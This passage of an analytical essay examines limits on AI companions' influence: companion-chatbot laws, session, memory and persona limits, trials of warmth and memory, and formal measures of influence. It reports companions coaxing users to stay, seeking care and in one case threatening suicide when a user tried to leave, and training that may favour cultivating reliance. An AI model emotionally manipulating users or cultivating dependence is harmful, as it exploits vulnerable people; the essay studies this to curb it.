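Of these, Character.AI's rule goes furthest, because it removes the kind of conversation in which a relationship could form. The American notices leave session length, memory and persona unchanged. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that a reminder interrupts the growth of emotional attachment. In the model, that would mean a lower η or a faster decay of reliance. It wouldn't amount to a reset, and it would come late. At one message a minute, the first three-hourly notice appears after 180 rounds, while the reset in the example above had to come after 15. (The example's values don't come from a real product, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

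An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no such clause. A later analysis from the California Legislature says amendments also dropped the notices every three hours for users not known to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals and suicide protocols each year, but they don't have to report how long people talk to the chatbot or how much they rely on it.

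China's approach is broader. According to 辛's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), the New York and California laws let users choose what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the draft Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and expect designers to build in protective values. The draft also included an alert after two hours of continuous use (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026).

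All three governments define the services they regulate by their emotional or social character, so their rules address loyalty more than practical dependence. The rules would not cover the navigation assistant or most coding assistants, however much people depended on them.

### How limits fail

A session limit restricts how long a system can benefit from cultivation but not how intense the cultivation can be. After 14 cultivating messages, influence in the fifteenth round is 0.13 with η = 0.01 and 0.77 with η = 0.1. Training may still favour intense cultivation under a limit that is short enough to discourage mild cultivation, so developers should calculate the limit from the strongest message the system can produce. They would have to recalculate it whenever a new model is more persuasive.

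A reset also returns influence only to its starting level, which may be far from zero. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were willing to adopt a model's answers from the first conversation. Suppose influence starts at 0.5, with the same values as in the 15-round example. Cultivation is then not worthwhile in a session of any length, because influence has too little room to grow. An audit for a motive to cultivate would find none, yet the person would begin every session with half of their guarantee gone.

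Rules that protect people by category have a similar weakness. An age limit, for example, does not protect a recently widowed man of 50 who talks to a companion chatbot every night. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize China's measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and propose also considering users' mental condition.

Companies can also follow the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose. A product could end each session after 15 messages but then show a "continue" button, leaving no time for the user's reliance to fade. SB 243 doesn't define a continuing interaction, so an operator could argue that a short pause restarts the three hours between reminders. The law also doesn't expressly stop the chatbot's character from delivering the reminder, perhaps with a remark about how much it will miss the user. The reminder is mandatory only for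 users the operator knows are minors, which gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages.

New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions or preferences, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A system must do all three to be covered, so an operator could also avoid the law by dropping the unprompted questions while keeping the memory and the personal conversations.

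Anyone checking a limit should therefore test whether it changes behaviour, not only whether it is switched on. To test a reset, they can compare how readily people follow the AI's advice at the end of one session and at the start of the next. If the two figures are the same, the session limit is not resetting the AI's influence.

Even a well-designed limit can fail if the people who control it give way. Oberman notes that those who maintain a cap may use the system themselves. Customers can also apply pressure. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users one day after withdrawing it, and attached users could demand longer sessions or fuller memory in the same way. A legal requirement usually takes longer to change than a product setting, which a company can easily reverse under such pressure.

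### What limits cost

A cap blocks good advice along with bad. Suppose the driver makes 500 trips a year, and following the assistant saves her ten minutes per trip. If she follows it on 60% of trips, she saves 50 hours a year. Under a 2% cap, she saves less than two hours. Losing that much benefit isn't justified for navigation, where most bad directions do little harm, but it could be for advice on whether to leave a marriage.

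A reset would make users explain a medical history or a half-finished project again in every session, and some of GPT-4o's users complained about losing this kind of shared context. Developers might reduce the problem by keeping a file of practical facts that the user can read and edit, and discarding the record of personal conversations. This would limit reliance only if the personal record is what builds it, which trials of memory could test. Hard session limits can cut off someone who is describing suicidal thoughts, so they need an exception for emergencies or a handover to a crisis service.

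For an assistant that helps with practical tasks, scoring sessions separately in training is the least disruptive limit to start with, because users keep the assistant's memory and their long conversations. It may still make the assistant worse at help that produces results only over weeks, such as teaching. Caps are justified where decisions are easy to count and hard to reverse. Companion products are the hardest case, since people come for the continuing relationship. A limit strict enough to keep reliance low would remove much of the product's value to them, and Character.AI has accepted that loss only for minors.

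## Checking structural limits against studies of people

A rule against companionship personas is based on the assumption that warmth makes people attached to an AI, and a limit on memory is based on the assumption that the AI's knowledge of them makes them attached. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested both assumptions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed to the end. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session, and about 87% answered a survey roughly a month later.

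The AI was Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta released in 2024. The researchers controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and talk about itself as a friend would, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Each participant got one of five vector strengths, from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged.

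The researchers also randomly assigned each person to emotional and personal topics or to debates about UK policy, and to an AI with or without memory. The AI with memory received summaries of the person's earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. The other started fresh every day.

Kirk and colleagues chose steering over written instructions partly because users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. They simulated users who asked the AI, midway through a conversation, to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models given their persona by a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. A ban on companionship that a developer writes only into the prompt is therefore not a structural limit, because users can undo it during a conversation.

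### Warmth and personal topics

The main comparison was between the two warm doses and the two cold ones. Warmth raised separation distress (how sad people felt when the week's conversations ended) by 6.0 points out of 100. The table shows its effects on other measures, alongside the effects of emotional topics.

| What people reported (0–100 scales) | Warm AI compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
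|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warmth mainly changed how people felt about the AI, while personal topics did more to make them rely on it. Some of the difference in reliance may come from the survey questions. They asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice, and a debate about UK policy offers less advice to act on than a conversation about personal topics. But the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and it should have stayed about the same if it came only from the wording of the questions.

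Keeping an assistant away from personal topics might therefore reduce reliance more than making it colder. The trial provides little evidence that this restriction would do ordinary users much harm. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. That average is weak evidence of how the restriction would affect someone in acute distress with nobody else to talk to.

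A persona limit also has to go far enough. Attachment peaked at the moderate dose of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the AI's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. A developer who tones down an overbearing companion only slightly could make people more attached to it.

The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a smaller, three-week experiment that varied how much a chatbot disclosed about itself. The chatbot's disclosures led people to disclose more in return and to feel closer to it. This suggests removing invented life stories from a persona first, since a ban on them would directly target this effect.

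The ratings in Kirk's trial also bear on the cost of cultivation in Oberman's model. Participants rated the warm versions as helpful as the cold ones, but 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable. This kind of cultivation does not seem to lower approval, so a reset would not remove the motive for it.

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. If both trends continued linearly, the gap would close after about 11 more sessions. A developer who trains on ratings from a user's second month might therefore reward warmth much less than one who trains on first impressions.

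Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew while enjoyment fell in 23.0% of participants, counting people by the direction of each trend. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who got a warm AI instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who got a warm AI with emotional topics instead of a cold one with political topics. Companion products usually combine warmth with personal conversation, so limiting only one of them leaves part of the risk.

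None of these outcomes measures influence in the strict sense. The researchers also had the AI discuss moral dilemmas with participants and talk to them about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, but they will report those results in a separate paper. Until that paper is published, the trial can show which limits reduce attachment and self-reported reliance, but not which ones make people less likely to do what the AI recommends.

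### Why erasing the AI's memory is not a reset

Participants noticed whether the AI had a memory. When asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with the memory version averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. But memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes. It moved people's view of the AI 3.0 points toward "friend" and made it seem 4.5 points more conscious, but it didn't make the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it didn't detectably change participants' mental health.

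The trial was large enough to detect an effect of memory on reliance as big as the effect of topics, though it could have missed an effect of a point or two. Each memory group had about 1,000 people, the same as each topic group, where the estimate for reliance had a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

Warmth may also make people think an AI remembers more than it does. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version thought it remembered more, by 13.2 points. If a company removed memory but kept the friendly persona, users would still have some sense that the AI knows them.

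The participants without memory talked to an AI that started from nothing each morning, the most complete reset a product could offer. But separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across the conditions. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect people's approaching loss of access. Either way, the attachment was in the participants, so no product setting could erase it. A memory limit therefore doesn't guarantee a reset, even if a safety case lists it as one.

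The goodbyes in the trial fit this reading. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them leave at once or stay longer to say goodbye. In the main trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. The researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so other differences between the groups could explain some of this gap.

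People may even carry a relationship over to a different product. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had an AI companion talked once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot they had never used. By the third week, they had begun to see it more as they saw their own companion. Some people may rate every chatbot highly, which would produce part of the similarity but wouldn't easily explain why the two sets of ratings started apart and then moved together.

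### Whether the trial understates memory

A defender of memory limits could reply that the trial was a weak test. Four weeks of short chats leave little worth remembering, and summaries fed to a 2024 model are a poor imitation of a companion that can bring up a remark from months earlier. Some GPT-4o users, after all, complained of losing a history they had spent many months building.

The best support for this reply comes from *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 24 university students talked with a voice agent that recalled earlier conversations, for about five minutes a day over ten sessions, and gave ratings on seven-point scales after each one. When a student rated the agent's memory one point higher, their comfort with sharing personal matters was about 0.17 points higher in the next session, after allowing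 for how comfortable they already were. This comfort was also the only one of five measures that grew reliably, by roughly 0.7 points over the ten sessions.

People may disclose more to an AI that seems to remember them, which would give it more to remember. The effect of memory could then build up over months, in which case Kirk's trial would have covered only the beginning.

But every student in the study had the agent with memory, so Sumida and colleagues could compare only students' impressions of how well it remembered. Students who had enjoyed a session or felt familiar with the agent rated its memory higher the next time, and one of the two memory questions was about whether the agent understood them. The relationship may therefore have made the agent seem to remember, as warmth did in Kirk's trial.

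One student said that after the agent forgot her cat's name, she treated the sessions as language practice. This suggests that forgetting can weaken a relationship. Yet in Kirk's study, participants whose AI forgot everything each day became about as attached as those whose AI had memory. Perhaps forgetting disappoints people only when they have come to expect the AI to remember.

Current evidence suggests that memory is a less promising target for limits than persona or topic, at least in the first month. Settling the question would require a trial that randomizes memory among people who have used a companion for at least six months. Developers may still have good reasons to limit memory, such as protecting privacy or preventing a system from tailoring its persuasion to what it knows about someone. Sumida and colleagues didn't study persuasion, and Kirk's results on it are among those reserved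 for the separate paper.

### Session length and frequency

Participants in Kirk's trial talked to the AI for no more than about ten minutes a day, and many still became attached. No company or law has set a limit that strict for companion products. The trial had no group with unlimited time, so longer sessions might well have been worse. It also paid people to come back every weekday, which a real product cannot do.

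Other studies suggest that how often people return matters more than how long they stay. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive their own dependence on AI, those who felt dependent reported using chatbots several times a day. Their accounts suggested that frequency and changes in behaviour over time were better signs of dependence than session length.

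Among Character.AI users who answered a follow-up survey for *Living with AI Companions* (2026), those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them (odds ratio 1.95). Whether they had used them for companionship made no clear difference. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, describes a study lasting several weeks in which heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more reliance and loneliness. Keen or lonely people may use chatbots more, so these findings don't show that cutting their use would make them less attached.

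A minimum gap between sessions may work better than a limit on their length, because a gap would give reliance time to fade, while a length limit lets a user start again at once. No trial seems to have compared the two.

Most people's use of companion chatbots may fade even without structural limits. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to daily sessions with either a companion chatbot or word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued using the chatbot at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had continued playing. Only 6 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered were still using it. Researchers had asked these people to try a companion, and people who seek one out may find it harder to stop.

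### What keeps people from leaving

Studies of committed users can show how a problem arises, but not how common it is. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports detailed interviews with 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, asked them for care and pushed the relationship forward. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide.

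A session timer does little about messages like these. If a companion writes just before the cutoff that it will be lonely, the user may feel guilty all evening and return as soon as the app allows. A rule against engagement-seeking output addresses the message itself. Chen and Hiniker attribute the pattern to companies that profit from attached users. Interviews and chat logs can't show whether a company intended the pattern or a model imitated the melodrama in its training text, but the rule would be needed either way.

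Teenagers describe similar feelings. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The writers describe feeling guilt, obligation and grief toward companions they knew were artificial. The researchers' keyword search favoured posts about attachment and distress, so the posts can't show how common these feelings are among teenagers.

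Namvarpour and colleagues also identify memory as one reason a companion feels like someone the user has a past with. This fits poorly with Kirk's results. But users experience warmth and memory together and can't easily tell which caused their attachment, so the randomized trial deserves more weight on this point.

Strong reliance doesn't always come with visible harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app. They found behaviour linked to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but signs of harm in only 10.5%. These figures would miss any harm that users never mentioned to the companion. Still, a uniform limit would restrict many people to protect a few, and Nguyen and colleagues argue for interventions that grow stronger as worrying behaviour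 recurs. Unlike a simple structural limit, this approach would require tracking each user's reliance.

### Reminders and labels

New York and California rely on notices that a chatbot isn't human. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a label on 1,500 UK adults, who each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people's attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 with a prominent label that said the content was AI-generated. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot.

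The likely reason is that people didn't need the label to know they were talking to an AI. In every group, including those who saw no label, 98% or 99% said afterward that they had been talking to one.

A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for a particular position and to hide that aim. In this group the shift fell to 6.3 points, and people rated the chatbot 5 points colder than those who saw only the label. The notice appeared on the survey page, and the chatbot had no information about who had seen it, so it couldn't adapt its arguments. The disclosure was therefore a structural limit, and it cut persuasion roughly in half.

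Companion products would have trouble copying the experiment's notice. The researchers could show people the chatbot's written instruction to persuade, but a model that learned in training to build reliance may have no such instruction, and its developer may not know about the tendency. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice, which matters for a product that someone opens every day.

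The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding lonely users they are talking to a chatbot could harm them. Their opinion paper is summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so the reminder may encourage the disclosure that makes them attached. It may also make an isolated person feel more alone. No trial supports either this argument or the laws they criticize.

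California's notice also suggests taking a break, but no published trial seems to have tested that suggestion. An operator could easily test it by showing it to a random half of users and recording how many stop and how soon they return.

### Moving to other services

A limit on one product may send people to another. In an interview with The Verge, reproduced in Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that when the company first restricted users under 18 in 2025, their number shrank because they "went into other platforms, which are not as safe." He offered no figures, and a company under pressure to restrict its product has an interest in saying that restrictions drive users to less safe ones.

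Users who want to avoid such limits have other places to go. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that individuals have launched dozens of homemade companion platforms since larger companies came under pressure to tighten their safeguards. One developer built Seewa AI in three weeks. It tells users that their conversations are encrypted and private, but he can read all of them.

If attachment carries over to new chatbots as easily as Hwang's results suggest, a person who switches may within weeks rely just as heavily on a service with fewer protections. A company therefore can't tell from a fall in its own usage figures whether a limit worked. It would have to ask the people it restricted what they use now. Nobody has published such a survey, so the size of the problem is unknown. Rules that cover a whole market would reduce the problem, though a regulator may struggle to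 find an app that one person built in three weeks.

### Harm from sudden loss

A limit can hurt people who are already attached to an AI. Character.AI gave its users under 18 about a month's notice of its ban and capped their chats at two hours a day in the meantime. Even so, a 13-year-old quoted in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* said she was losing her memories with the bots, and another teenager wrote of crying for days. Others had used the app for comfort when they couldn't reach a friend or therapist.

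A change in a chatbot's personality can have the same effect as a shutdown. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes the account of a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion during a lonely year. After an update made it colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and left the service. A developer measuring reliance on its own product would count that departure as a success, despite the user's distress.

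Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), who used chatbots for emotional support, also experienced unannounced changes as a sudden break in a relationship. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down.

All of this is testimony from people who were upset enough to speak up. In Kirk's controlled trial, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version of the AI felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The people in the coldest group had talked to a cold AI all month, so the result doesn't show what happens when a warm one turns cold. But it is a reason not to make a companion abruptly formal in its last days.

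The timing of a limit therefore matters as much as its strictness. A developer can apply a persona limit to new users from their first conversation, before they become attached. For existing users, it could reduce the persona's warmth in steps, announce each step, let people keep a copy of their conversations and offer help to those who are struggling. No trial has compared gradual with sudden withdrawal, and gradual withdrawal leaves users reliant for longer. That delay is easier to justify for a companion whose users are mainly lonely than for one that gives them dangerous advice.

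## Estimating the influence an AI holds

An influence penalty and any limit that tightens as a person's reliance grows both need an estimate of how much influence the AI has. This could be an estimate of either influence exercised or influence held. Influence exercised is how far the AI has changed what a person does. Influence held, which makes up an influence reserve, is how far the AI could change what they do if it sent different messages.

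Usage logs can't show how much influence an AI holds, because they contain only the advice it gave. If a navigation assistant has always recommended the road the driver would have taken anyway, nobody can tell from the logs whether she would now take whatever road it names.

### Four measures in one example

Researchers have proposed several formal measures of power, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose the driver chooses each morning between the coast road, which is worth 1 to her, and the motorway, which is worth 0. Without the app, she always takes the coast road. With the app, she follows its recommendation with probability ε = 0.6.

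*Deviation from what she would have done alone.* *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines the AI's power as the largest deviation it could cause:

largest deviation = max over messages of TV(behaviour with the AI, behaviour alone)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the app always recommends the motorway, she takes it with probability 0.6 instead of 0, so the largest deviation is 0.6. Influence exercised is the deviation under the app's actual messages, without the maximum. If the app actually recommends the coast road every day, its influence exercised is 0.

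*The value she can still guarantee.* This is the measure behind channel loss:

guaranteed value = max over her plans of (min over messages of value to her)

Her best plan is to intend to take the coast road every day. The worst messages send her to the motorway 60% of the time, so she can guarantee 0.4.

*Empowerment.* Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005. It is the information capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states:

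empowerment = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here I(a; s′) is the number of bits that the resulting state s′ reveals about the action a, and p(a) is how often she picks each action. Without the app, the road she ends up on shows exactly which one she intended to take, so the capacity is 1 bit. If the app always recommends the motorway, we learn little about her intention from finding her there, and the capacity falls to 0.25 bits.

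*POWER.* Turner and colleagues defined this in 2021, and it averages the best value a person could attain over many possible goals:

POWER = average over reward functions of (max over plans of value)

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, and each road's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Without an app, she takes the better road and gets 2/3 on average. If an app always names the same road, and she follows it 60% of the time and otherwise takes the better road, her average is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/2, or about 0.57.

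| Measure | No AI | App always recommends the motorway | App always recommends the coast road | App recommends whichever road she asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deviation | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest deviation | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Guaranteed value | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

An app that recommends whatever route its user asks for leaves empowerment and POWER at their original values, although it could start recommending the motorway instead tomorrow. Only the largest deviation and the guaranteed value reflect this unused influence, because both cover messages that the app could send but doesn't. A developer could make the other two measures reflect it by also calculating them for the worst messages the app could send.

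### Where each measure fails

Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting. It shouldn't depend on an assumed distribution of goals, because the person has particular goals. It should capture the ability to steer outcomes rather than good luck. It should be zero when the AI's messages have no effect and, when the person always complies, equal the power of an agent acting directly. Finally, it should yield a loss, the gap between what the person could once attain and what they can attain now.

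POWER fails the first two. If each road is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.60, a drop of 20% instead of 15%, though nothing about the driver or the app has changed. If ε rises to 1, so that she has no say, POWER is still 0.5, because the road she ends up on is worth 0.5 on average.

Empowerment fails the fourth requirement because it does not depend on what she cares about. If she liked both roads equally, the motorway app would still cut her empowerment to 0.25 bits, even though she would lose nothing of value.

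Deviation also doesn't measure value. A change that takes her to a hospital in time counts the same as one that takes her into a ditch. Oberman considers this acceptable in a measure of threat, and he uses the guaranteed value to measure the loss. He needs both because deviation meets the third requirement and the guaranteed value meets the fourth.

He also holds that the guarantee meets the second requirement. That is true if one calculates a guarantee for every set of values a person might have, but it is less clear for the single guarantee that matches her actual values. If both roads were worth 1 to her, she could guarantee herself a value of 1 even if the app chose for her every day.

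These disagreements matter less for tracking one person over time. Oberman proves that if the AI can recommend anything the person could do, a higher ε never raises the guarantee, whatever the person values. A developer who only wants to know whether the driver has lost power since January can therefore use ε. But the choice of measure matters for a penalty, because a penalty also depends on the size of the estimate.

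### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that an AI could be built to increase. They begin with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, the capability C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is then

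I = log₂ of the sum over goals of C(g)^ζ

The suggested value of ζ is 2. Someone who can choose with certainty among k different goals has log₂ k bits. Squaring rewards reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth 0.

If the goals are driving on the coast road and driving on the motorway, the driver scores 1 bit without the app (leaving out the discount). With the motorway app, her capabilities for the two goals are 0.4 and 1, so her score is log₂(0.16 + 1), or 0.21 bits. If ε rises to 1, her score falls to 0 bits, as it should. The measure uses a model of how the person actually behaves, including their mistakes, so her score would also fall if she forgot the way to the coast road, even without advice from the app.

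The result depends on which goals are listed. It falls from 1 bit to 0.21 bits with the original list, but from 1.58 bits to 1.11 bits if the list also includes "arrive at work", which either road achieves. The choice of goals therefore has some of the same effect as the assumed distribution in POWER.

The measure also uses the AI's actual policy, so an app that recommends whatever she asks for would leave her with the full 1 bit. An earlier version, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), assumes people plan as if the AI will take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding, which gives the AI a reason to make binding commitments. But the final score still uses what the AI actually does, so both versions would need modification to measure a reserve. Both papers are theoretical, and neither estimates the measure for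 real people.

### Predicting how preferences will shift

All of these measures require predicting how people would respond to messages they haven't received. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to do this for software that selects items for a feed.

Researchers trained a neural network on the ten-choice histories of 7,500 simulated users. The network infers a user's current preferences from their past choices, and training adjusts it until those preferences explain the next choice. The researchers then used the network to simulate how the same kind of user would change under a new recommender before anyone deployed it.

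They didn't try to define a good change in preferences. Instead, they measured how far users moved from a course the researchers were willing to trust. One trusted course was no change at all, and another was the change that a recommender showing random items would cause. The distance is

D = sum over time of the average of (x·u − x·u_safe)

Here x is the item the user chose, u is the user's preferences under the new recommender, and u_safe is the user's preferences on the trusted course. The products x·u and x·u_safe are the item's value under each set of preferences. D is large when people enjoy what they choose only because the recommender has changed their preferences.

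A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by users' new preferences but −0.08 when judged by their initial ones, a distance of 7.57. The distance was 3.72 for one trained only for immediate engagement. With the random recommender as the trusted course, the distances were 8.58 and 3.70, respectively.

These figures use the users' true preferences, which the researchers knew only because they had programmed them. Using the network's predictions instead gives the long-term recommender distances of 4.30 from initial preferences and 3.53 from the random course, or 57% and 41% of the true distances. For another recommender, trained on users simulated by the network, the estimates were 95% and 61% of the true distances. In both cases the network's estimates correctly ranked the recommender as worse overall than one trained to avoid such shifts. The estimates were therefore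 more reliable for comparing recommenders than for measuring the size of the shift.

Real users would be harder to predict. Carroll and colleagues built a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they had to assume a rule connecting preferences to choices. Random recommendations are also a poor baseline for an adviser, since nobody would use a navigation app that gave random directions. A version of the product that gives plain answers might be a better baseline.

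The method predicts the influence that one recommender would exercise. To estimate the influence an AI holds, a developer could use the method to search for the recommender that would influence users most. The method's predictions would probably be least accurate for that recommender, because past data contain few users who have experienced anything so extreme.

### Reading conversations and scoring replies

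In their analysis of Claude.ai conversations, Sharma and colleagues distinguish the potential for disempowerment from disempowerment that has occurred. They use the analogy of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands their own health, and so has the potential to disempower the patient even if the doctor acts well. This distinction is close to the one between influence held and influence exercised.

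One language model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was the potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. Users showed signs of actually adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of acting against their own values in 0.018%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one problem, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

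The ratings are approximate. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a test, and more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. Being within one level is a lenient standard, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every human rating except "severe".

A more basic problem is that each rating is based only on what one conversation contains. The scale closest to an influence reserve measures reliance, from using the AI as one tool among many to being unable to function without it. A conversation gets a high rating only if the user reveals this dependence, and the driver who can no longer find her way to work has no reason to type that into her navigation app. The researchers also couldn't tell whether anyone's reliance was growing, because they couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

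A developer can test how a model replies to invented user messages instead of reading real conversations. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they expect to support people's control over their own lives. These include leaving important decisions to the user, helping users learn and declining to act as a friend or partner. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 user messages, and another model scored each reply by deducting points for specific faults.

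Average scores ranged from 24.2% for asking clarifying questions to 42.1% for respecting a user's unusual values. Scores varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for keeping social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. A developer could use a test like this to catch a sudden change between versions.

The scoring model agreed moderately with the average of several human raters (0.583 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual raters agreed less with the average of the others (0.320). People evidently disagree about which replies support agency, and some would object to giving a companion product a lower score for agreeing to act as one.

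The benchmark measures something closer to η, the reliance a message builds, than to ε. Even this reading assumes that low-scoring replies make people more reliant, which Sturgeon and colleagues did not test. They used single replies to simulated users and advise against trying to maximize the score.

### What randomized trials can isolate

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that tests of a model alone can't measure influence, because an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already believe and how long they have used the system. Randomized trials can measure the effect on people directly, and her team has run them with almost 100,000 participants.

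Gausen reports that the most advanced models had an effect of 12 to 16 percentage points in a persuasion study with 77,000 people. In another study, 16,000 people played games that gave them an incentive to withhold information from an AI partner, and the AI systems were better than humans at extracting it.

Such trials come closer than usage data to measuring the influence an AI holds, because the researchers decide which way the AI pushes and see how far people move. But a single conversation with a stranger measures persuasion, which doesn't require a reserve of influence.

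To isolate a reserve, researchers would have to randomly assign people different histories with the AI, then have the AI try to influence everyone in the same way. If it moved long-term users by 20 points and newcomers by 12, the reserve would account for the 8-point difference. Kirk's trials follow this general design, but the results that would show such a difference are still unpublished.

### Why the estimates are hard to trust

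#### Averages hide who is affected

An average ε of 0.1 could mean that everyone follows the AI on a tenth of their choices, or that one person in ten follows it on all of them. The second case is much worse for the people concerned. Heitzig and Potham address this by combining people's individual scores in a way that gives most weight to those with the least power:

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

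With ξ = 1, the total is 0 if two people have 1 bit each, and −0.32 if one has 2 bits and the other has none. For a simpler measure, a developer could report the average along with the share of users whose ε exceeds some level.

#### Small effects build up

Most trials would miss the effect of a single message with η = 0.01, but without decay, 100 such messages raise ε from 0 to 0.63. Following real users for longer is also difficult because the users may change. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that Claude users had rated. They couldn't tell whether the models had changed, people had become more willing to confide in them, or different people were leaving ratings.

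#### The baseline moves

Every measure of influence compares what a person does with the AI to what they would do without it, and that baseline can change as their skills fade. Suppose the driver could once secure a value of 1 on her own, but after a year without practice can secure only 0.7. If ε is 0.6 and the app turns hostile, she can guarantee 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28.

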